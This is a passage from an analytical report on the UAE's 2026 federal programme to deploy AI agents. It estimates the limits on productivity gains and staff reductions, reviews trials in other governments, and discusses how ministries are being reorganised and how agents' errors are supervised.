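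In June more than 300 people from 50 federal entities met to discuss which operations to convert first. Zawya reported that their criteria included the number of transactions a year, how often the operation runs and how many people it serves. They also considered whether an operation already had clear written procedures, up-to-date data and some automation. A busy service probably takes up many staff hours, but one that is already largely automated has few hours left to save. Each entity had 90 days to launch one service or operation, and such a short deadline favours those that are already automated.

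Some outside evidence suggests that half is a realistic share. The World Economic Forum assessed 70 government functions and found that about 50 per cent combined fairly high potential for agents with manageable difficulty, according to Aljundi's *World Economic Forum Highlights UAE Model for Agentic AI in Government Transformation*. But the Forum counted functions, not the people who perform them. Cybersecurity monitoring and checks on the performance of computer systems were among the functions most ready for agents, and few of the 80,000 can be doing either.

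### A ministry with ten services

Suppose a ministry has 1,000 employees and ten services. It converts five of the services and reports that it has reached 50 per cent. Those five might be minor services that take 10 per cent of staff time in total, or the ministry's main business, which takes 90 per cent. The agents might only assist staff, saving 20 per cent of the time spent on each converted service, or do most of the work and save 80 per cent. The table shows the staff time freed in each case, expressed as full-time posts.

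| Share of staff time in the five converted services | Agents save 20 per cent of it | Agents save 80 per cent of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 20 posts | 80 posts |
| 50 per cent | 100 posts | 400 posts |
| 90 per cent | 180 posts | 720 posts |

The ministry has met its target in all six cases, but the share of total staff time it frees ranges from 2 to 72 per cent. All the percentages here are invented. To calculate real ones, ministries would have to record how long their staff spend on each service, which the target does not require.

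Freed time also does not always add up to a post that a manager can abolish. If the time equivalent to the 20 posts in the first row is spread evenly across the ministry, it comes to about nine minutes a day for each employee. If instead 100 people work only on those five services, and agents take over 80 per cent of their work, their office needs only 20 of them. A conversion that barely affects the ministry's total can therefore remove the need for most of the posts in one office.

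Internal operations may matter more for the number of posts than public services do, although officials have talked more about the services. Bolton and Ainsley (2026) argue in *Government may need to rethink its search area* that AI savings in Britain will probably come more from back-office work than from chatbots that deal with the public. They are consultants who advise governments on this kind of work, so they have an interest in the subject. Their argument still makes sense for the UAE, since payroll teams do similar work in all 59 federal bodies.

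### Whether 80,000 people can do the work of 800,000

Al Gergawi wants 80,000 trained employees to match the output of 800,000, so each of them would have to produce ten times as much. This increase goes far beyond anything in that table.

A short formula shows what this would take. Suppose agents speed up a share *p* of staff time by a factor of *s*, while everything else takes as long as before. Work that used to take an hour now takes (1 − p) + p/s hours. Output per person rises by the inverse of that:

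**Productivity gain = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)**

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it can be sped up. The factor *s* has to account for the time people spend checking the agent's work. If a clerk used to spend 50 minutes on a file and now spends five minutes reviewing the agent's work, *s* is 10.

| Share of staff time that agents speed up (p) | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | No staff time at all |
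|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 50 per cent | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90 per cent | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

If half of staff time is converted, the gain cannot exceed 2, however good the software is, because the other half of the work still takes as long as before. At that limit, the 80,000 would have the capacity of 160,000. Even the 75 per cent that two central bodies have pledged would cap the gain at 4, if they measured it in staff time. A tenfold gain requires *p* to be at least 0.9, and at exactly 0.9 the converted work could take no staff time, even for checking. If agents reached 95 per cent of staff time, they would have to make that work 19 times as fast for the same gain.

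The make-up of the federal workforce is a further obstacle. Schools and universities account for 38 per cent of federal pay. If their staff spend half of their paid hours in front of a class, and pay is roughly proportional to time, classroom teaching alone takes up 19 per cent of all federal staff time. Even if all other work took no staff time, the government would gain only a factor of about five. Counting the work of nurses and border inspectors as well would lower that factor further.

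The best defence of the claim is that the formula assumes the mix of work stays the same, whereas agents could also do work that nobody does now. If a tax authority's auditors examine one return in ten, it could have agents examine them all, and it would then cover ten times as many returns with the same auditors. Some offices might well reach figures like the 800,000 in this sense. But the extra capacity would go to new work, so it wouldn't make nine out of ten auditors unnecessary.

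The project's strategy track also has a tenfold target, for the speed of complex decisions. This target is easier to meet and has less to do with posts. A decision that takes ten weeks may involve three days of work and long waits for signatures. If the ministry removes the waits, it can decide in one week, but the decision will still take three days of work.

In the same speech Al Gergawi cited a much smaller figure, saying that global studies show AI can raise productivity by more than 40 per cent "in some sectors". He was talking about the economy as a whole, so this isn't a forecast for ministries. If the federal government did raise its productivity by 40 per cent, its 80,000 employees could do the work of 112,000, about a seventh of the number in the ambition. To achieve that, agents that made tasks ten times as fast would need to take on only the tasks that now fill just under a third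 of staff time.

An estimate for the public sector is lower still. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, argued in 2024 that AI could partly automate more than 40 per cent of public sector tasks and save a fifth of workers' time. That saving would let them do 1.25 times as much work in the same hours. The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026), which cites the estimate, notes that critics attacked the institute for using AI in the analysis.

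### From productivity to posts

A productivity gain reduces the number of posts only if the amount of work grows more slowly than the gain:

**Posts needed = present posts × growth in work ÷ productivity gain**

At a gain of 1.4, the federal government could do its present work with about 57,000 people, 23,000 fewer than it has. If its work grew by 40 per cent over the same period, it would need all 80,000. The table also includes a gain of 2, which is the ceiling when agents reach half of staff time, and a gain of 1.06, which is roughly what British civil servants reported from an AI assistant in 2024.

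| Growth in work | Gain of 1.06 | Gain of 1.4 | Gain of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75,500 | 57,100 | 40,000 |
| 20 per cent | 90,600 | 68,600 | 48,000 |
| 40 per cent | 105,700 | 80,000 | 56,000 |

A tenfold gain in productivity with no extra work would leave 8,000 posts. Nobody in the government has suggested such a cut, and the ambition of 800,000 makes sense only if officials expect to find much more work for people to do.

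Some of that extra work may come from people using AI to send governments more complaints, court claims and other requests. Chris Schmitz of the Hertie School in Berlin and his co-authors documented 84 cases of this, which they call "agentic flooding", in 11 countries. The Straits Times reports that most of the cases involve chatbots that draft polished, legal-sounding text. In *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* (Bowie, 2026), a senior British official under the assumed name David Black argues that public budgets have always relied on many people not claiming what they could. He expects companies to start claiming it for them in return for a cut.

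The effect of this in the UAE is hard to judge. If the extra requests are routine permit applications, agents can handle most of them and staff will hardly notice. Complaints and appeals would be worse for staff, because agents are most likely to pass those to a person. Mira, the government's new personal assistant, will presumably bring in more requests too, because it makes asking easier.

Managers then have to decide what to do with the time they free. *Government workforce planning* (2026), from the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, says an organisation can cut staff, give its existing clients a better service, or clear backlogs and serve more people. It also warns that employment contracts, concern for staff wellbeing and the way people use spare time can limit what an organisation gains from the savings.

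The federal government could use a small productivity gain to leave the 7,842 vacancies in the 2026 budget unfilled, which would be easier than dismissing staff. If the 80,000 are all current employees, a gain of about 10 per cent would let them cover the work of every vacancy. An entity in that position could pause recruitment, and its employees would see unfilled posts or longer shortlists for promotion well before they saw dismissals.

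Planners who overestimate the gain can leave a service short of staff. The National Audit Office reports that Britain's prison and probation service once underestimated the staff it needed to manage offenders' sentences by about 34 per cent, or 5,400 full-time people. The service later accepted that it had to review its assumptions about how long each activity took. A federal entity that cut posts expecting a gain of 1.4, but got 1.1, would be short of more than a fifth of the people it needed.

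### What AI trials in other governments measured

The UAE has published few measurements of staff time apart from the hours saved by the federal HR assistant. Britain has published far more, mostly about Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams.

The largest British trial gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations from the end of September to the end of December 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day. That average comes from a survey in which 7,115 users chose a range for their own saving, from under five minutes to more than an hour, and the trial had no comparison group. On a working day of seven and a half hours, 26 minutes is just under 6 per cent, which gives the gain of 1.06 used above.

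Microsoft presented the result as equivalent to giving 1,130 people a full year back every year. The figure appears to come from multiplying 26 minutes by all 20,000 licence holders, including the majority who didn't answer the survey. No department could have cut 1,130 posts on that basis, because the time saved was spread in small amounts across 20,000 people's working days.

The Department for Business and Trade measured time savings more strictly in its own pilot of 1,000 Copilot licences. It asked staff to keep a diary for a week, and about a third did. When someone didn't use what Copilot had produced, or had done a task only because they had Copilot, the evaluators counted the time spent as a loss. They still found small savings on most kinds of task, the largest on written work. But the department's report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), found no evidence that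 these savings had improved productivity, and colleagues without a licence hadn't noticed any improvement either.

In January 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs Britain's benefits system, published a better-designed study. DWP (2026) compared survey answers from 1,716 Copilot users with those of 2,535 similar staff who didn't have it, and adjusted for differences in job, grade and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day, about 4 per cent of the working day. Even this may be too high, because keen employees were more likely to get a licence, everyone reported their own times and there were no measurements from before the trial. If all 80,000 federal employees in the UAE saved 19 minutes a day, the total would equal about 3,400 full-time posts.

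DWP's staff used much of the time Copilot saved them for other work, such as planning and project delivery. The department was not trying to reduce posts, and Civil Service World's *Copilot trial* notes that DWP did not use Copilot to make decisions or replace staff. The study therefore shows how employees use saved time when their employer has no plan to reclaim it. A ministry with a savings target might behave differently.

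The size of the gain varies a great deal with the work:

- More than 1,000 technical staff in 50 British departments saved about an hour a day with AI coding assistants, according to ITPro's *UK government programmers trialed AI coding assistants from Microsoft, GitHub, and Google* (2025).
- In a ten-month French trial, an assistant cut the time staff spent on writing by about 12 per cent and on summarising documents by 16 per cent. Someone who writes for two hours a day would save about 14 minutes.
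- The Central Bank of Ireland ran a randomised trial with 143 staff, so chance decided who was in which group. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) concludes that the software can raise performance significantly but that the effect depends on the task. The bank tested only two tasks, one on understanding documents and one on data analysis.
- British probation officers used a transcription tool in more than 150,000 meetings between October 2025 and February 2026 and saved over 25,000 hours, Bowie reports. That is ten minutes a meeting, or the time of roughly 35 full-time officers over those five months.

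Staff who process cases or meet the public seem to save less time. In the autumn of 2025 the British government asked all civil servants whether AI saved them at least an hour a week. *People Survey 2025* (Dunton, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of the 343,961 respondents said yes. The share was 57 per cent at the science and technology department but 22 per cent at both DWP and the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC). Heloise Dunlop, a researcher at the Institute for Government, a London think tank, told Bowie that a job-centre adviser with back-to-back appointments has few chances to save an hour.

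These results are a poor forecast for agents. The Copilot trials tested 2024 software that drafted or summarised something when an employee asked. AI has become much more capable since then, and an agent that checks an application and issues the permit does the whole task for the employee. At a permit counter, the gain could be many times 6 per cent. The trials are more useful as a warning. They saved minutes across thousands of jobs without freeing up posts, and better software won't change that unless managers reorganise the work.

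### Headcount in governments that already use AI

None of these trials measured an effect on headcount. Britain's civil service had 555,000 staff at the end of 2025, its highest level since 2006, according to the National Audit Office. HMRC, including the agency that values property, added 4,570 people during 2025 as it strengthened its checks on taxpayers, while the Cabinet Office lost 1,225. A decision to collect more tax can easily add more posts than an AI assistant saves. AI may still have saved some posts, since the total might have grown even faster without it.

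Britain has cut civil service jobs through budgets and exit schemes. The Institute for Government reports that the Cabinet Office plans to cut 1,200 jobs and the Department for Business and Trade, which found no evidence that Copilot raised productivity, plans to cut 1,500. All 17 main departments have promised workforce savings for the three years to 2028–29, and most expect AI and other digital tools to provide some of them. The National Audit Office found that the published plans don't explain how departments arrived at the figures.

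The Dutch government went further in October 2026, when it announced that it would cut 25,000 civil service jobs, about 15 per cent, to save €3.5 billion a year from 2035. Police and defence are exempt, but some ministries, inspectorates and agencies could lose up to 60 per cent of their staff. *Dutch government jobs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the accompanying plan for AI is not due until 2027. The government therefore chose the size of the cut before setting out how AI would make it possible.

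According to the two formulas, if the amount of work stays the same, a 15 per cent cut in staff requires productivity to rise to about 1.18 times its current level, and a 60 per cent cut requires 2.5 times. For the larger cut, agents would have to cover tasks that take up at least 60 per cent of staff time. The Straits Times reported that Marieke Blom, chief economist of the bank ING, called the government's ability to meet its targets "the big question" and said that more hiring had followed earlier cuts.

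The UAE has set a target and a deadline for its use of AI agents, but it has not set a figure for posts. A cut on the Dutch scale would remove 12,000 of its 80,000 federal posts.

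## Which tasks the agents take over and what staff do instead

Officials describe most of the federal government's first agents as tools to help employees. The clearest exception is the assistant for personnel matters, which answers questions and completes requests by itself. Staff will probably notice larger changes as agents spread through back offices and the public starts requesting services through Mira, which will be possible from March 2027.

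### The four agents launched in May

Dubai Media Office described each of the four agents in about a sentence in its account of the retreat on 20 May. It did not list the data each agent receives or name the person who signs off its work. Only the third column of the table comes from that account. The inputs and the remaining human work are inferences from how such offices usually operate.

| Agent | Probable input | What officials say it does | What probably stays with employees | Assisting or deciding |
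|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Purchase requests, bids, past contracts | Supports procurement teams and streamlines sourcing | Choosing the supplier, negotiating, signing | Assisting |
| Tax audit | Tax returns, invoices, company accounts | Improves data verification and tax reviews | Questioning the taxpayer, settling the amount owed | Unclear |
| Customer happiness | A customer's question, service rules, case records | Gives service staff quick access to information | Talking to the customer, deciding what to do | Assisting |
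| Technical support | Fault reports, system logs | Manages IT services and assists technical teams | Fixing unusual faults, approving risky changes | Some of each |

Before a ministry buys 500 laptops, a procurement officer writes the specification, looks for suppliers, compares their bids and chases missing documents. An agent could do much of the work of comparing bids and chasing documents, then draft a recommendation for the officer. The officer would have more time to resolve problems with suppliers, such as an invoice for 500 laptops when only 450 were delivered.

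That division of work fits the World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026), which ranks 70 government functions by how ready they are for agents. Preparing and awarding tenders comes 6th, while managing contracts and suppliers comes 41st. A team of experts scored each function from one to four on its potential and on its difficulty and risk, and the ranking is the first score minus the second. The scores are judgements about governments in general, and nobody tested an agent on all 70 functions. The Forum produced them with Capgemini, a consultancy with a commercial interest in such projects.

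The tax agent has the vaguest description. The agent might read every return and flag an invoice that appears in the buyer's accounts but not in the seller's, leaving an auditor to find out whether someone made a typing error or hid income. It might also choose which companies to audit, a decision that itself has consequences for them. The Forum's experts scored fraud detection high for potential (3.67), but its risk score (3.00) was also among the higher ones. If the agent flags more returns than the auditors can follow up, their workload will grow.

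The customer happiness agent helps the employee on the phone, who no longer has to search three manuals while the caller waits. The same kind of software can answer the caller directly. The World Economic Forum reports that AI tools now process 90 per cent of more than a million enquiries to the support team for Diia, Ukraine's national app for government services. A UAE ministry that made this change would need far fewer people for simple questions. The remaining staff would deal mostly with complaints, which the Forum ranks 39th for readiness, compared with 2nd for giving out public information.

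Officials say the technical support agent both "manages IT services" and assists the technical team, so it may act on its own in routine cases, such as resetting a password. A German pilot gives some idea of how much time agents could save. The Federal Employment Agency used an agent to turn requests for software changes into "tickets", the structured task descriptions that developers work from. At about 20 tickets a day and 20 minutes each, the agency's team could save around 150 hours a month on this one narrow task, equivalent to one full-time post.

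### The HR assistant and its 170,000 hours

FAHR launched its HR AI Agent in September 2025, eight months before the government presented its "first cohort" of agents. An employee types or speaks a request in Arabic or English, and the agent checks that person's data in Bayanati, the federal personnel system, before handling the request. In routine cases, it does the task in place of the personnel officer.

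According to FAHR's *UAE Government Launches HR AI Agent* (2025), the first version of the agent offered 108 services to more than 50,000 employees. It would automate 80 per cent of their self-service HR transactions and respond instantly to 80 per cent of their legal questions about HR. FAHR expected this to save around 170,000 working hours a year in technical support and legal services.

A full-time employee who works 225 eight-hour days puts in 1,800 hours a year:

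**170,000 hours ÷ 1,800 hours per post = about 94 posts**

With longer holidays and a 1,600-hour year, the saving would be 106 posts. Either figure is small next to a workforce of 80,000: 94 posts is roughly one in 850, and even 106 averages fewer than two for each of the 59 federal bodies. But the saved hours come from the people who run HR help desks and answer legal questions, and 94 posts could be a large part of that group.

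The 170,000 hours are a forecast. The results that the Federal Authority for Government Human Resources published in April 2026 did not include the hours actually saved. By then the agent offered more than 136 services and handled over 80 per cent of enquiries automatically, in no more than seven seconds.

An agent can answer a large share of enquiries while saving a much smaller share of staff time. Suppose an office gets 100 questions. Eighty are simple and take an officer five minutes each, and 20 are difficult and take half an hour each. An agent that answers all the simple ones handles 80 per cent of the questions but saves only 40 per cent of the officer's time. The seven-second figure measures how fast the agent answers, not whether the answer is right. An employee who gets a wrong answer about a notice period may rely on it and resign before any lawyer sees the conversation.

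The World Economic Forum describes personnel officers shifting towards workforce planning, staff development and improving performance. This is fairly plausible, because the Forum's own ranking puts training 54th, workforce planning 58th and managing employees' performance last of 70. But a ministry needs only a limited number of workforce planners. Someone who has spent ten years answering questions about leave may also find that the new work requires statistics.

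### Internal work that agents are likely to take first

At the June workshop where federal entities chose their first projects, more than 140 officials worked on ten areas of internal operations. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Brings Together 50 Federal Entities to Advance Agentic AI in Government* names eight of them: human resources, procurement, finance, legislative affairs, internal audit, communications, facilities management and digital transformation. Maryam Al Hammadi, the Secretary General of the Cabinet, leads this part of the programme.

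Invoice checking scores well on all four of the officials' criteria: transaction volume, effect on users, process maturity and data readiness. A ministry pays many invoices, suppliers notice when payment is late, the steps are in a manual, and the amounts are already in a database. Disciplinary hearings score badly because they are rare and each depends on what people say in the room.

The table roughly matches the eight areas to functions in the Forum's ranking, and the last column is an inference from those matches. The numbers in brackets are ranks out of 70, where 1 is the most ready for agents.

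| Area | More ready for agents | Less ready | Staff exposed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Preparing and awarding tenders (6) | Managing contracts and suppliers (41) | Tender clerks and junior buyers |
| Finance | Monitoring financial performance (9), payments (14) | Budget planning (53) | Accounts and payment clerks |
| Digital transformation | Monitoring computer systems (3) | Carrying out organisational change (69) | IT support staff |
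| Internal audit | Detecting fraud (13) | Investigations (66) | Auditors who mainly check records |
| Human resources | Recruitment (16), joining and leaving formalities (22) | Managing performance (70) | HR help-desk staff |
| Communications | Monitoring the media (19) | Adapting content into other languages (48) | Media monitors |
| Legislative affairs | Documenting the legislative process (20) | Analysing legal frameworks (45) | Legal records staff |
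| Facilities management | None in the top half | Managing buildings and assets (50) | Staff who log repair requests |

Accounts clerks, tender clerks and HR help-desk staff look the most exposed, because their work meets the officials' criteria and every ministry employs some of them. An agent that checks invoices for one ministry can do the same for others with fairly small changes. Teachers and nurses would mainly be users of these agents, when applying for leave or reporting a broken projector.

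A low rank doesn't make a job safe, because the Forum's experts gave a function fewer points for potential if software simpler than an agent could do it. This may be why adapting content into other languages ranks only 48th, although translation software has been good for years. A ministry's translator could still lose work to that software.

Policy staff may face agents sooner than the ranking suggests. The Forum puts most policy work in the bottom half, including forecasting (43rd), drafting options (49th) and assessing a policy's impact (68th), because it requires judgement and relies on scattered or qualitative data. But the UAE programme has a separate part for policy work, which opened in August. In November the Cabinet approved a strategy with a target of at least halving the time needed to develop strategies, Gokulan reports. An analyst who used to spend a month collecting examples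 from other countries may get a draft from an agent in an hour, then need several days to check that the examples are real.

### Service counters and Mira

Mira, the personal assistant for citizens and residents, could change front-office staff's work more than any of the four agents. In *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027*, Saseendran (2026) reports that the government will begin with services for residency, identity documents, passport renewals, education and healthcare. The government aims to offer all its services through Mira by the end of 2027.

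Currently, a resident who wants to add a newborn to the family's residency file has to work out which office to approach and which documents it needs. Mira is supposed to work this out from a request in the person's own language, fetch information government entities already hold, and prepare and present the documents. Counter and call-centre staff spend much of their time explaining these things, so they would have less work even if an official still approved every application. Staff who speak languages such as Urdu or Tagalog would also lose some of the advantage that gives them.

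Ukraine has a similar assistant, Diia.AI, which lets people ask for an official income certificate in ordinary language and receive it within minutes. Between its launch in September 2025 and the World Economic Forum's report the following April, more than 290,000 people used it and it issued over 7,000 certificates, so fewer than three in 100 users got one. The rest presumably asked questions or tried to get something it could not yet provide. Mira may likewise affect enquiry desks quickly and the offices that make decisions more slowly.

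The Forum's ranking supports that order too. Issuing and suspending licences is 18th, verifying identity is 33rd, and assessing eligibility for a service or benefit is 61st. An employee who renews passports for people whose details haven't changed is more exposed than one who decides whether a family qualifies for support.

For now the project is creating work. Mohammad Al Gergawi said at the launch in November that more than 1,000 people were working on the effort to make the UAE's government services the best in the world. Some may be contractors or may have done similar work before, so this isn't a count of new posts. By comparison, the HR assistant was expected to save working time equal to 94 posts, less than a tenth of that number.

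### Supervising agents as a new job

The Inter-American Development Bank expects that when agents take over the steps of a process, people will move to designing the process, supervising the outcomes and stepping in when exceptions arise. The federal government has announced arrangements for supervising outcomes and handling exceptions.

In October 2026 Omar Al Olama described a "control tower" (*burj muraqaba*) for agents across the federal government. According to Khalil, it records what agents do and how they reach decisions, and lets AI systems and employees audit those records continuously. Al Olama said it would reduce the risk of agents straying from the path set for them. Experts in Computer Weekly's *UAE’s push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* urge governments to turn written policies into operational controls, and the control tower is a measure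 of that kind.

The number of people needed to supervise the agents depends mainly on how much of the agents' work they review. The AI company Presight says it processes two million decisions a day within the government. If each took three minutes to review, reviewing them all would take 100,000 hours a day, or 12,500 people working eight hours each, which would be a sizeable part of the federal workforce. Reviewing one in 100 would take 125 people. Many of these decisions are probably too trivial to review, and not all of them are federal.

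AI systems will presumably do most of the reading, since they can go through every record. They are good at spotting duplicate payments, but they are less reliable when the checker and the agent it checks use the same underlying model, because both may misread an unusual contract in the same way. Employees would then be most useful on the cases where both systems make the same mistake, but those are hard to find.

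The other new task is helping applicants whose cases an agent can't finish. The UAE Government's guide to designing services with agents requires entities to provide human support "when needed". An entity could meet this requirement with a named officer who knows the rules well and has the authority to overrule the agent, or with a call centre that can only read out the agent's answer. The call centre is cheaper but gives applicants little help.

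A permit clerk now handles a mix of easy and difficult files, and learns the rules on the easy ones. If agents take the easy files, the clerk will have only difficult ones, and a new employee will have nothing simple to start with. The World Economic Forum warns of a related problem, that employees who rely too much on agents may lose the critical judgement they need to step in.

### Whether people will catch an agent's mistakes

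Checking a sample finds common errors faster than rare ones. Suppose an agent issues 100,000 permits a month and gets one in 1,000 wrong, so 100 people receive a wrong decision. Each month, employees recheck 1,000 permits chosen at random. On average, one of those will be wrong, but in about 37 per cent of months (0.999 to the power of 1,000) the sample will contain no errors, and even perfect checkers would find nothing.

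Checkers also miss errors, especially after several hundred correct files. If they notice only half of the wrong decisions they review, they will find no errors in about 61 per cent of months. A ministry could improve these odds by choosing the sample less randomly, for example by rechecking every refusal, or by adding known errors to the sample. Adding known errors would also measure how well staff catch mistakes, which a record of approvals can't do.

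The best-known criticism of the UAE plan concerns what happens when nobody catches them. Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, a former digital minister of Slovenia, called the plan "reckless" in a commentary for Project Syndicate, which Taipei Times (2026) reprinted on 7 May. They based their case on earlier failures:

- In the Netherlands, a system that treated dual nationality and foreign-sounding names as signs of risk wrongly accused about 35,000 families of childcare benefit fraud.
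- Australia's Robodebt scheme pursued 433,000 welfare recipients for A$1.7 billion in supposed debts between 2015 and 2019.
- Arkansas and Idaho used algorithms in place of nurses to assess how much home care people needed. Some disabled people lost between 20 and 50 per cent of their care, until courts stopped the use of these systems.

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh see three dangers in these cases. An agent's mistake can reach thousands of people before anyone notices, whereas a caseworker's usually affects one. An agent also decides in a sequence of steps, so the cause may be impossible to trace by the time harm appears. The person affected has to prove that the system is wrong, which is hardest for people with little time, money or knowledge of the language. They add that no training programme can deal with all of this in two years.

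The Arkansas and Idaho cases are the most relevant to staff because the states removed nurses from the assessment, and the nurses were the people most likely to notice a bad result. Besides filling in the form, a nurse who visits someone with cerebral palsy can see when it has missed something. A ministry that counts only the minutes its staff spend on each file could make the same mistake as the states.

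The cases are weaker evidence about how often automation fails, because Ramos and Stojmenova Duh chose three disasters, and systems that work well don't become scandals. The Dutch and Australian programmes were also designed to find people who owed money, while the first UAE agents mostly help staff with purchasing, information and computers. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh's warning applies better to Mira, whose first services will include residency. One of their examples is a migrant worker who loses legal residency because a system can't read his employer's filings.

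Automation also has an advantage that they don't discuss. If an agent misapplies a rule, the ministry can correct it once and search the records for everyone affected, rather than having to find 50 different mistakes made by 50 clerks. That only helps if someone discovers the error, and Robodebt ran for about four years.

The commentary appeared before the government launched the four agents and five months before Al Olama described the control tower. His remarks address part of it, though he does not seem to have meant them as a reply. A complete record of each step would make a bad decision much easier to trace, but the burden of proof would stay with the applicant, who would still have to persuade someone to look at the record. The Week's *Human-centric AI* (2026) describes the UAE's approach as keeping people in control of "consequential decisions". That would protect the migrant worker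 only if the government counted a refused residency renewal as consequential and had an employee read his file before sending the refusal.

The November strategy also aims to improve the quality and accuracy of the government's work by 90 per cent. If this means 90 per cent fewer errors, an office that now gets 50 files in 1,000 wrong would have to cut that to five. To prove the improvement, the office would need to know its error rate before the agents arrived, and someone would have to recheck a good number of old files by hand.

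### What was in use by December 2026

The government can launch a service months before people can use it. It launched Mira on 23 November 2026, but the first services will not be available until March 2027. So the launch of the four agents in May does not prove that procurement officers or tax auditors were using them that summer.

| System | Position in early December 2026 | Published figures |
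|---|---|---|
| HR assistant | In use since September 2025 | 136 services, over 80 per cent of enquiries, replies within seven seconds |
| Four agents of 20 May | Launched, extent of use unclear | The launch account gives aims and no measurements |
| First projects from the June workshop | Due around September, after 90 days | Results unclear |
| Inception42's agents | In early use by July, according to the company | Results unclear |
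| Control tower | In place by October, according to Al Olama | Results unclear |
| Mira | Announced, first services due in March 2027 | None possible yet |

Inception42, the G42 unit that is putting agents into federal entities, may have the largest deployment. Circuit reported that its chief executive, Ashish Koshy, said in July that the rollout had a fixed timetable and that government agencies were beginning to use the systems. Al Bayan's *تعاون بين «إنسبشن42» و«مايكروسوفت» لنقل وكلاء الذكاء الاصطناعي إلى التشغيل الفعلي* (2026) reports that G42 announced the same month that Inception42 would work with Microsoft to move agents into live operation. "Beginning to use" could mean a trial with a dozen employees or a system handling a whole ministry's payments, and Koshy's company benefits if people assume the larger deployment.

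The HR assistant has the most informative published figures of the systems in the table, but even those omit the information that matters most for staffing. FAHR could provide much of it by comparing the hours its help desks and legal staff worked in the year before September 2025 with those in the year after.

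## How ministries are being reorganised and judged

Each federal minister or agency head now leads a team that must introduce AI agents into their organisation, and will be appraised partly on its progress. Between April and early December 2026, the government added committees, deadlines and a new AI authority to advance the work. It does not appear to have announced any ministry closures or job cuts as part of the project.

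### From Sheikh Mansour to the ministry teams

Sheikh Mansour oversees the project for the President. He chairs the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, which reviewed the project's timetable, aims and stages on 1 July, according to Aletihad's *Chaired by Mansour bin Zayed, Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development* (2026). The same meeting also covered the labour market, strategic reserves and changes to visa rules. As chairman of the National Committee, Al Gergawi has the narrower job of getting the project carried out.

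Four names have been used for what is probably the same committee. Officials spoke of a "taskforce" in April and an "executive committee" in May. The name National Committee was in use by June, and a WAM report in Al Bayan on 17 August referred to a "Higher Committee".

Below the committee are five tracks, which Al Gergawi presented at the May retreat. The table follows the report of his speech in Aletihad.

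| Track | Leader | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and training | Ohood Al Roumi, Minister of State for Government Development and the Future | Train 80,000 employees |
| AI technologies and data | Omar Al Olama, Minister of State for AI | Set procedures and guidelines for adopting agents, and provide secure infrastructure |
| Operations and institutional support | Maryam Al Hammadi, Secretary General of the Cabinet | Move 50 per cent of internal operations to agents |
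| Strategy and governance | Huda Al Hashimi, Deputy Minister of Cabinet Affairs for Strategic Affairs | Make complex decisions ten times as fast and improve their accuracy and quality by 100 per cent |
| Government services | Mohammed bin Taliah, Assistant Minister of Cabinet Affairs | Move 50 per cent of services to agents |

Three of the five track leaders work at the Cabinet secretariat or the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs, and none runs a ministry with a large front-line staff. Schools and universities account for 38 per cent of federal pay, but no track leader comes from education. Most of the people setting the pace of the reorganisation will therefore not have to rearrange a large workforce themselves.

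If the project leads to a reorganisation of ministries, the strategy and governance track is a likely starting point. In August the track's leaders divided its work into seven areas, including "structures and governance" and "government performance", according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project*. They also discussed how to classify tasks and how to connect federal entities to reduce duplication. Reducing duplication could mean that two ministries stop building the same agent, but it could also mean that they share one payroll office, which would affect their current payroll staff much more.

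Finally, each entity has its own team, led by its minister or agency head. According to Dubai Media Office, the other members are the senior managers for services, operations, digital transformation and AI. The head of human resources is not listed, though a minister could presumably add them. Without that person, a team could redesign an office before anyone has checked how many of its staff are about to retire or where the others could go.

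### What the appraisals cover

In April, Sheikh Mohammed gave four criteria for appraising ministers, directors general and whole entities. The official text from Dubai Media Office lists them as ability to adopt the change, speed in implementing the new standards, understanding of the new technology, and mastery of AI tools in creating new ways of working. People often shorten the rule to "speed", which is only one of the four.

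Speed is the easiest of the four criteria to measure, because anyone can count how many services a ministry has converted by a certain date. Whether a minister understands AI is more open to dispute. Sheikh Mohammed did not say how much weight each criterion would carry or what would happen to a leader who did badly. None of the four directly concerns the quality of the service or the treatment of staff. The April plan did include continuous assessment of performance and impact during the rollout, but described it as a basis for deciding when to expand the project.

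The arrangement also creates a conflict of interest, because the team that sets an entity's targets and indicators works under the minister, whose own appraisal depends on the results. A cautious minister could choose targets the ministry is sure to meet. The National Committee could prevent this by setting common indicators or checking the figures itself.

Managers pass the pressure on to ordinary employees. A director general who has to report progress will ask each department which procedures it has converted, and the department heads will ask their staff to help. For many civil servants, the first effect of the project may be extra meetings about how they do their jobs.

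### The 90-day deadline

In June, 50 of the 59 federal entities attended a workshop in Dubai. As a first test of speed, the National Committee's leaders gave each of them 90 days to choose a service or operation and prepare it for agents.

Accounts differ on what an entity had to have ready by the end of the 90-day sprint. Middle East AI News' *UAE launches 90-day agentic AI sprint across 50 federal entities* describes the task as a "full agentic AI service launch". The WAM report, published as Sharjah 24's *UAE advances government AI transformation plan* (2026), lists three phases: exploration, design and implementation planning. An entity could complete all three without having a working agent.

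The later evidence fits the more modest version. WAM reported the workshop on 10 June, and the 90 days counted from then ended on 8 September. The next day Sheikh Mansour's council discussed the results of the project's first phase, which consisted of training, surveying the government's work and setting priorities. It also reviewed projects that ministries had submitted, but those would be launched "in the coming phase", according to Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026). Some entities may have had an agent running by then, but overall the 90 days seem to have produced a list of projects.

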